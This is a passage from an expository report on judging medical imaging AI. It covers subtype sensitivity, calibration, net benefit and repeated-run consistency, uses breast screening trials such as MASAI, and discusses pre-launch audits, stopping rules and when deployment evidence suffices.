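A total weighted by severity is better than a plain count of errors, but a hospital still can't learn from a total which patients the AI will miss, or whether a radiologist reading the same scans would find them. Several other measures could provide this information, and the first section's hypothetical set of 10,000 scans is a good test of them. In that set, the AI is more accurate overall (95.55% against 93.6%), but it misses 40 of the 100 dangerous cases, while the experts miss 10.

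### Sensitivity by subtype

The simplest remedy is to calculate sensitivity separately for each subtype. These are the results for the example, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Experts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (9,000 healthy) | 94% (93.5% to 94.5%) | 96% (95.6% to 96.4%) |
| Sensitivity, common mild form (900) | 90% (88% to 92%) | 95% (93% to 96%) |
| Sensitivity, rare dangerous form (100) | 90% (83% to 95%) | 60% (50% to 69%) |

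The AI's weakness on the dangerous form is now obvious, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the two intervals are so far apart. In a study a tenth of the size, the AI would find six of ten dangerous cases and the experts nine. The intervals would then overlap, at 31% to 83% for the AI and 60% to 98% for the experts, and the same weakness could be mistaken for chance. Homeyer and colleagues therefore advise developers of pathology software to test each relevant subset separately, collect enough cases of each and report confidence intervals. Even then, the breakdown covers only labelled subtypes and doesn't measure how much harm each miss does.

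Researchers can summarize the breakdown with worst-subtype performance, the lowest sensitivity on any subtype. In the example, this is 60% for the AI and 90% for the experts. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can't raise it by improving on common, easy cases.

However, the subtype with the lowest score may not be one that matters. The limb X-ray model described earlier was weak on degenerative joint disease, which rarely harms anyone when missed. The lowest of many noisy estimates is also likely to be too low. If a system truly finds 90% of the cases in each of 20 subtypes, and the test set contains 20 cases of each, there is a 59% chance that at least one subtype will show a sensitivity of 75% or less. The lowest score tends to fall as developers test more subtypes, so relying on it gives them a reason to test fewer.

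### Operating points and calibration

A hospital runs the software at one operating point, so it needs the sensitivity and specificity at that point. Researchers should fix the point before they see the test results, because otherwise they can pick whichever setting suits those cases. Reporting these two measures would expose a failure like the Adelaide hip-fracture model's at Stanford, where sensitivity fell by 20 points while the AUC barely changed. But it doesn't expose the problem in the example, where the AI has the higher specificity and the higher overall sensitivity (91.5% against 90%).

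Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 measures and discuss how to choose the operating point. They advise against maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because that treats the two as equally important. They see no sound basis for a fixed minimum either, such as 90% sensitivity. The same minimum can mean acting on very different levels of risk, depending on the prevalence and specificity. In the example, the AI and the experts both meet a 90% minimum, although the AI misses 40% of the dangerous cases.

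If the AI gives probabilities, a hospital should also check its calibration, which can be poor even when the AUC is good. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

Suppose the AI in the 10,000-scan example gives a 72% probability of disease to every scan it flags and 1% to every scan it clears. It flags 1,275 scans, of which 915 (71.8%) show disease, and clears 8,725, of which 85 (0.97%) do. Its probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated for the disease as a whole, but 0.46% of the patients it clears have the dangerous form, nearly four times the 0.12% among patients the experts clear. A separate probability for each form would show this difference.

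Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful, either. A program that gave all 10,000 patients a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell any of them apart.

### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost is the previous section's severity-weighted total divided by the number of patients. With the same weights, it is 0.4585 for the AI and 0.199 for the experts. If every error has a weight of 1, expected cost equals the error rate, which instead favours the AI, so a reliable ranking depends on well-chosen weights.

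Net benefit derives the weight from a question that doctors and patients may find easier to answer: how likely would the disease have to be before you would act, for example by having a biopsy? In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) assume that the answer shows how a person weighs a false positive against a missed case.

Call this risk p. For a patient whose risk is exactly p, acting and not acting are equally good. Acting brings a benefit B if the patient has the disease, with probability p, and does harm H if not, with probability 1 − p. The two balance when p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A false positive therefore cancels out p/(1 − p) of a true positive, and with n patients

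net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p/(1 − p)

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At p = 10%, the ratio is nine to one, so the results for the 10,000 scans are:

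- Experts: 900/10,000 − 540/10,000 × 1/9 = 0.0840
- AI: 915/10,000 − 360/10,000 × 1/9 = 0.0875

The AI's lead of 0.0035 is worth as much as finding 35 more diseased patients in every 10,000 without any extra false alarms.

People differ in the risk at which they would act, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit against p, which gives a decision curve. They also plot the results of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, which always has a net benefit of zero. For the example, some points on the curves are:

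| Risk at which one would act | False alarms tolerated per case found | Experts | AI | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.0889 | 0.0908 | 0.0816 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0872 | 0.0896 | 0.0526 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0840 | 0.0875 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0765 | 0.0825 | −0.1250 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0360 | 0.0555 | −0.8000 |

At a threshold of 50%, a false alarm counts as much as a case found, and net benefit equals accuracy minus the share of healthy patients. Choosing between readers by accuracy therefore means assuming that nobody should act on a risk below 50%. But Vickers and colleagues suggest that most men would want a prostate biopsy once their risk reached a level between 10% and 40%, and clinicians consulted about ADNEX gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for more extensive surgery.

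When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ADNEX model's cancer probabilities, which had been too low, accuracy and F1 became worse. The correction moved more women above the 10% threshold, so the model found more cancers but raised more false alarms. That can be a good trade for someone who accepts nine false alarms per cancer found, but accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

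Net benefit can also help choose between models when other measures can't. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, a later paper on the method, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so AUC and calibration alone couldn't show which model doctors should use.

But in the 10,000-scan example, the AI has the higher net benefit in every row, because the formula counts every missed case alike. The remedy is to split the cases found by subtype. Suppose doctors would act on a 10% risk of the mild form but on a 1% risk of the dangerous one. Finding a mild case is then worth 9 false alarms, and finding a dangerous case is worth 99, or 11 times as much:

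split net benefit = (mild cases found + 11 × dangerous cases found − false alarms ÷ 9) ÷ n

The experts score (810 + 990 − 60)/10,000 = 0.1740, and the AI scores (855 + 660 − 40)/10,000 = 0.1475. If the threshold for the mild form stays at 10%, the experts score higher whenever doctors' threshold for acting on the dangerous form is below about 5%.

Even without the split, net benefit is more sensitive than accuracy to a change in the mix of patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a version of the formula into which a hospital can put its own prevalence:

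net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

At the second hospital in the section on distribution shift, where half of the diseased patients have the dangerous form, the AI's sensitivity is 77.5%. At p = 10%, its net benefit falls to 0.0735, below the experts' 0.0840, although its accuracy is still higher than theirs.

If a missed case costs 1 and a false alarm costs p/(1 − p), net benefit equals prevalence minus expected cost. The two measures therefore rank readers in the same order at the same operating points.

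### Shared misses and repeated runs

A hospital that wants to use the AI as a second reader also needs to know the share of diseased cases that both the AI and the experts miss. The table for the 10,000 scans doesn't give this share, because it counts each reader's errors separately. If the errors are independent within each form of the disease, both miss 0.85% of the diseased cases. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 5.5%.

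Whether the AI and the experts miss the same cases matters most for the dangerous form. If their errors there are independent, the AI will find six of the ten cases that the experts miss, but if they share a weakness, it may find none. The AI could therefore be a good second reader even if it would be a poor replacement for the experts. However, the share of cases that both miss doesn't account for false alarms, and an arbitrator may still overrule the reader who was right.

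Sensitivity also doesn't show whether an AI makes the same errors every time. An AI with a sensitivity of 60% on the dangerous form may find the same 60 of 100 cases on every run, so a second run would find nothing new. But if it has a 60% chance of finding each case on each run, flagging every scan that either run flags would cut the expected misses from 40 to 16. This matters particularly for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time.

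Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this consistency in 18 models with 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

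C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six gets only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. If their errors had been independent, that average would have been about 60%, so the errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. Small differences between models on a single try also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

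Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A second run could help only with the questions it sometimes got right. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant within a family of questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

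These weren't medical questions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent. They got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once and never saw the variants. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. A radiologist who reads the same scan twice may also change her mind, so a fair comparison would repeat cases for both the AI and the experts.

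### When is the headline number a safe guide?

None of these measures would change the choice if the AI were at least as good as the experts on everything. Divide the patients into groups, with the healthy as one group and each subtype as another. Write s for a group's share of patients, c for the cost of an error in that group, and a and e for the AI's and the experts' error rates. Then

AI's expected cost − experts' expected cost = s₁c₁(a₁ − e₁) + s₂c₂(a₂ − e₂) + …

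Because the shares and weights can't be negative, no term is positive if the AI's error rate is no higher than the experts' in any group. The AI is then at least as good as the experts under every mix of patients and every set of weights. If an AI passes this dominance test, relying on the headline number is safe. When errors within a group differ in severity, the AI must do no worse than the experts on each kind of error to pass.

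When the AI is worse than the experts in even one group, the experts will do better overall if that group is large enough or errors in it are harmful enough, as happens in the example. If the AI missed nine dangerous cases instead of 40, it would pass the test, and nobody would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as a dangerous miss.

An AI that fails the test may still be the better choice. Suppose it missed 11 dangerous cases, one more than the experts. If a missed mild case counts as much as 5 false alarms, the experts would come out ahead only if a missed dangerous case counted as more than 405. A hospital might reasonably reject a weight that high and choose the AI.

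The test has to use the right groups, because an AI could match the experts on the dangerous form as a whole and still miss some unlabelled variety of it. The error rates also have to hold at the hospital that will use the software. The test doesn't measure how radiologists perform with the AI's help.

Chance also makes it impractical to require the AI to lead on every subtype. If it and the experts were equally good on 20 subtypes, it would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of leading on all 20. Researchers can instead agree in advance on the largest deficit they would accept for each subtype, such as five percentage points, and check whether the confidence interval rules out anything larger. If both sides find 90% of the dangerous cases and their errors are independent, it takes about 280 such cases for the interval around the difference to extend only five points either way. The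 Adelaide study included only nine subtle fractures, far too few to show whether its model passes this test.

### What the Metrics Reloaded experts recommend

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest effort to agree on better measures in medical image analysis. It presents the recommendations of 73 experts, developed through five workshops and nine surveys. Researchers answer a structured set of questions, such as whether some errors are worse than others and whether the test set has the same prevalence as the target population, and use the answers to choose suitable measures.

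For software that assigns a diagnosis to a whole image, the experts recommend using several measures together, including expected cost when some errors are worse than others and AUC to cover the range of operating points. They also want each class checked separately, because an overall score can hide poor results on one class. Every measure should have a confidence interval, and studies should normally publish the full table of right and wrong answers. The experts also advise researchers to examine relevant groups of patients and to repeat the test if the software's answers vary.

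No more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any part of the final framework. That is strong agreement, but Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for the "best" measure to test the framework against. The main dispute was about calibration. Some members doubted that separate calibration scores were worth reporting, because even a well-calibrated probability need not be a patient's true risk, as the example of the program that gives everyone 10% shows.

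Van Calster took part in Metrics Reloaded and later, with colleagues, recommended a shorter list for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome: AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. They reject F1, while Metrics Reloaded still allows a general version of it for checking individual classes. Neither list would automatically reveal the problem with the AI in the example. If the data have only one label for the disease, someone has to label the dangerous form as its own class before any of these measures can show the problem.

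### Objections to a longer list

Using more measures creates more chances to mistake noise for a real difference. If researchers test 20 subtypes at the usual 5% level and the AI and the experts are equally good on all of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding. Reddy, in *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, wants error analysis to be a main result of radiology studies, but warns that a breakdown without enough cases looks rigorous while showing only noise.

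This is a good reason to choose a few subtypes in advance, based on how much harm a miss would do, and to treat any other weakness as a lead to check on new cases. The headline number is often noisy too, so this isn't a good reason to go back to it. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference, most of which claimed that a new AI method outperformed earlier ones. Among the 126 classification papers, the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the typical test set had 500 images. The study estimates that in 86% of these papers, the chance that the winning method wasn't really better exceeded 5%. Establishing a gain of 0.01 would take at least 4,000 images. A large failure on a subtype can be easier to detect than a small overall gain. In the example, 100 dangerous cases were enough to reveal the AI's 30-point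 deficit.

Another objection is that hospitals rarely audit their experts this way, so the AI faces a stricter test than the people it would replace. That is unfair if researchers search only the AI's errors for weak spots. A sensitivity of 60% on some subtype is also hard to interpret without the experts' result, since the subtype may be difficult for everyone. Researchers should break down both sides' errors on the same cases. Software may still warrant more thorough testing before use, because one product can repeat its errors at every hospital that buys it.

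Finally, a hospital has to choose, and for that it may want a single number. Vickers and colleagues argue that the option with the highest net benefit is the best one, however small its lead. They accept that doctors may want more certainty before they change an established practice. A single number is reasonable at this last step, provided that the hospital calculates it from its own mix of patients and its own weights. Two hospitals could then start from the same study and rightly make opposite choices. They can do so only if the study reports more than a total:

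| What the study should report | What a hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| The AI's and the experts' errors on the same cases, by subtype, with confidence intervals | Apply its own mix of patients and the dominance test |
| Which subtypes the researchers chose before seeing the results | Tell planned findings from leads that need checking |
| All counts at an operating point fixed in advance, including cases the AI couldn't read | Estimate its own misses, false alarms and remaining workload |
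| A calibration plot, if the AI gives probabilities | Check whether a stated risk of 10% means 10% |
| Expected cost or net benefit, split by subtype, for a range of weights | See whether the ranking holds for the weights it accepts |
| The cases that both the AI and the experts missed | Judge the AI as a second reader |
| Results of repeated runs and close variants, if the AI's answers vary | Judge how far it can rely on a single answer |

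## What evidence should decide a deployment?

Even a study that reports all of these measures compares an AI with experts, while a hospital chooses between its current practice and a new one. The software might replace a reader, sort cases so that some get fewer readings, advise doctors as they decide, or check scans that doctors have already cleared. The hospital therefore needs a comparison between current practice and the whole new arrangement, including the people and their rules for settling disagreements.

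Results from reader studies may not hold in actual screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI for mammograms. In reader studies, the AI systems had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and the human readers 0.81. In studies that compared AI with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well.

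### One program, several uses

De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using a single program, Mia, on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, and Mia ran in the background. These are four of the 17, compared with ordinary double reading:

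| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks scans that the two readers cleared | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replaces the second reader only when it and the first both see nothing suspicious | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Combines the first and third uses | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

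Every row uses the same program and the same women, but the operating points differ. A service that misses too many cancers could reasonably choose a different row from one that is short of radiologists, and neither could make that choice from Mia's own accuracy.

Only the first use was tested live. Mia flagged 1,345 scans that the readers had cleared. Other radiologists reviewed them and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. De Vries and colleagues simulated the other uses from recorded answers, so they couldn't show whether a first reader becomes less careful or more careful when software replaces the second reader.

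Pooling studies of different uses of AI doesn't help decide a deployment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, found three prospective trials that compared cancer detection with and without AI in the workflow. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. In South Korea's AI-STREAM, AI advised a radiologist working alone and detection rose by 13.8%. In MASAI, also Swedish, AI both sorted the scans and advised the readers, and detection rose by 29%. The pooled increase is 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

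### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence so far for any of these uses. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to read the image before turning on the program's marks for suspicious areas.

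The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
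| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

A reader study could not have produced this table, because the radiologists were working in a real screening programme, with its usual rate of cancer, and could discuss difficult cases with colleagues. They could also overrule the AI, and they did. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The results already include the effects of any automation bias, shared errors and mistaken overruling, so nobody has to estimate them separately. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group having better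 readers.

The result for interval cancers is reassuring, but weaker than some reports suggest. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026), which reprints a press release from *The Lancet*, says that AI support reduced these diagnoses by 12%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not much worse, but it didn't show that AI support was better. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

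Many interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram. According to the press release, a reader could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers there. At that rate, even a perfect reader could have caught only 19 to 28 of the 93 in the double-reading group.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. A rough 95% confidence interval for the aggressive cancers runs from about half as many in the AI group to 8% more.

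The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and the AI group had more known cancers, 420 against 355. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance, and some would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Some evidence against a large amount of overdiagnosis is that screening found three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts in each group, and this type most often proves harmless.

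Even a trial as large as MASAI provides little evidence about rare cancer subtypes. AI-supported reading found fewer lobular cancers than double reading (31 against 40) and more triple-negative ones (16 against 6). In Lehnen and colleagues' German study, however, an AI from the same company did better on lobular cancers and worse on triple-negative ones. Chance could explain the lobular difference in MASAI, and the triple-negative difference is only just statistically significant.

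MASAI also tested one program on one make of machine in one country, and most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so a hospital that wants software to clear scans without a radiologist needs other evidence. Jessie Gommers said in the press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

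### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A Dutch study tested an arrangement in which AI alone would read some mammograms. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied it to 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. The AI estimated each examination's probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The team chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

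The AI was confident about 38% of the examinations. The arrangement would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI's AUC was 0.96 when it was confident and 0.87 when it wasn't, so the uncertainty measure identified the cases the AI handled well. Even on those cases, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists.

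This is a sensible way to divide the work because it uses the AI where it is reliable instead of depending on its average accuracy. But the radiologists had read the scans years earlier, without knowing that some might be left to software. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. They would be left with the harder cases, so removing 38% of the readings might save less than 38% of their time.

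A model can also be confident when it is wrong. For example, one that has learned to associate collapsed lungs with chest drains may confidently miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain. The Dutch team saw no difference between cancer types, but the data included only 366 cancers. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases, which would slightly reduce the saving.

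### Faster but no more accurate

An AI that advises doctors needs to be tested in trials where doctors use it, because an AI that performs well alone doesn't always improve their decisions. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

A 2026 trial called ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, a language model for diagnosis. The model has held the CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union, since March 2025. The trial randomly assigned 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway to work with or without the model, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). About a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. Each physician diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, first unaided and then with help. For help, the control group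 could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures before help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Only the difference in time was statistically significant. With about 120 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a gain or loss of ten percentage points in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the two ways of working are equally accurate.

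Saving almost two minutes per case is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, and a busy clinic might buy the software for that reason, but it shouldn't buy it to reduce misdiagnosis. The physicians' average confidence with Prof. Valmed was 57%, although only 33% of their first diagnoses were right. A doctor who is too sure may not order the test that would reveal the mistake. Written cases can't show how often that would happen, because they involve no real patients who could come back with worse symptoms.

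### Before launch

A trial elsewhere can show that an arrangement can work, but a hospital still has to check that it works with local patients and equipment. The safest way is a silent run like Kelly and colleagues' in Britain, which revealed far too many recalls before any women were affected.

A silent run also tests the systems and workflow around the model. In the Scottish study, a fault in old computer code stopped the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching Mia. Mia then rejected another 10% of examinations as outside its intended use. Either problem would have left a hospital short of readers if it had planned its staffing on a saving of 31%.

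False alarms are quick to measure. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 healthy patients, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 4% and 7%. Misses take longer to measure, so the hospital should add past cases with a known diagnosis, including as many of the dangerous subtypes as it can find. It can use some of these cases to reset the operating point and the rest to check the new setting. The manufacturer of Mia recommended recalibration, but De Vries and colleagues lacked the time and approvals to do it. They used settings from an earlier study at the same site, and Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% earlier.

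Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for finding failures that such totals conceal. The Adelaide hip-fracture audit is their worked example. It has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the software is for, what it should improve and which outcomes must never happen |
| Mapping | List the ways in which the software and the care around it could fail, and rank them |
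| Collecting evidence | Gather test cases, earlier results and a description of the training data |
| Testing | Review individual errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to cause failure |
| Reflection | Decide whether to continue, restrict, change or withdraw the software, and plan the next audit |

To rank the risks in Adelaide, the auditors scored each from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could cause injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and doesn't measure safety. It helps auditors decide which subtypes are worth labelling.

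The last kind of test is a search for the worst case. Researchers who tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays this way found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the left and right markers could mislead it. A hospital can run such tests without seeing the model's code, as long as the manufacturer lets it submit its own images.

Hospitals can act on the weaknesses they find in a model even if they can't retrain it. They can have a radiologist check the subtypes it handles poorly, or keep those patients out of the software's workload. This works only if someone can recognise the patients beforehand. Staff can see a metal implant or look up a patient's age, but they can't set aside subtle fractures before anyone has found them. Liu and colleagues add that excluding a group may leave it with worse care than everyone else.

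### After launch

A good audit can go out of date when a hospital changes its scanner, its patients or the software. Some warning signs appear within days, such as a change in the share of scans that the AI flags or can't read. Counting misses is harder, because the hospital learns of them only when it finds out who was ill. In the 10,000-scan example, 40 of the 8,725 scans that the AI clears show the dangerous form. If radiologists reread a random 5% of the cleared scans, they will see about two of the 40. Linking the AI's results to cancer registries, surgical records and later scans will reveal more, though often months or years afterwards.

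Without such checks, doctors may not notice that a system is weak. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was already in use when an outside test found that its AUC was only 0.63.

Hospitals also need a rule for stopping. Liu and colleagues describe "hard stop thresholds", minimum levels of performance that everyone agrees on in advance. If the software falls below one, the hospital stops using it at once, without first debating whether the problem is serious. Suppose it should find 90% of a dangerous subtype, and 70% would be unacceptable. Two possible rules for a batch of confirmed cases are:

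| Stop if the AI misses | Chance of stopping if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance of stopping if it has fallen to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more of 20 cases | 4% | 76% |
| 10 or more of 50 cases | 2% | 96% |

The second rule is better but slower. A hospital with ten such cases a year would need five years to apply it, while 20 such hospitals pooling their cases would need three months. Hospitals therefore have to monitor rare subtypes together. But pooling can hide a fault at one hospital, so each should still track its own false alarms and flagging rate.

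Switching off the AI can do harm too. If a screening programme had cut its staff in line with MASAI's reduction in readings, the remaining doctors would immediately have 79% more readings to do. They might also be out of practice. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, a stopping rule is credible only if the hospital has people who can take over.

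Regulators require part of this work. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must collect data on a product's performance and safety throughout its life. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties and requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people where appropriate, but the Act's rules won't apply to medical devices before August 2027. In June 2025, Great Britain tightened its rules on monitoring devices after sale. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting results by subgroup and planning how to monitor performance, but it isn't binding.

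Most of these duties fall on manufacturers, and the general rules set no minimum sensitivity for a rare subtype. A hospital that wants results for subtle fractures, or a warning before each software update, should make that a condition of purchase. Approval also doesn't show that doctors will do better with a product, as the trial of Prof. Valmed illustrates.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering this evidence takes time, and patients can die in the meantime. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the US. If MASAI's results carried over to a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, each year of delay would mean about 140 fewer cancers found at screening (95% confidence interval roughly 45 to 250). Some of the women whose cancers were missed would probably be worse off for a later diagnosis, but nobody knows how many.

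MASAI's final results came more than three years after its last enrolment, and other programmes introduced AI before then. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after the introduction of AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The review also cites a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the gain, but both results are consistent with MASAI's.

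Experts miss things too. Liu and colleagues note that the UK's breast and diabetic eye screening programmes routinely monitor their readers' accuracy, but that such monitoring is rare for other tasks. Lehnen and colleagues cite figures showing that German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

These are good arguments against demanding a trial like MASAI for every use. The evidence required should depend on what the hospital would lose if the software failed. An AI that checks scans after two radiologists have cleared them leaves both readings in place, so its main risks are extra recalls and extra work. A silent run and a closely watched pilot can measure those within months. An AI that replaces a reader or clears scans alone removes a safeguard, and the resulting misses may take years to appear. That use needs a trial with follow-up, or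 at least a gradual launch. If a health service can't equip all its hospitals at once, it can randomize the order in which they start and compare hospitals using the AI with those still waiting.

Where no expert is available, the AI should be compared with no reading at all. The AI in the 10,000-scan example finds 60 of 100 dangerous cases. That is a poor result compared with a radiologist's 90, but a very good one in a clinic where nobody would otherwise read the scans. Sánchez describes a trial in which software examined 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it could greatly benefit patients who would otherwise go unexamined.

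The clinic should first confirm that its images would otherwise go unread, since it may be able to send them to a radiologist elsewhere. It also needs somewhere to send the patients whom the software flags, because finding a disease does little good if nobody can confirm or treat it. Staff should tell patients who aren't flagged to return if their symptoms continue, because a false all-clear could keep someone at home who would otherwise have sought help.
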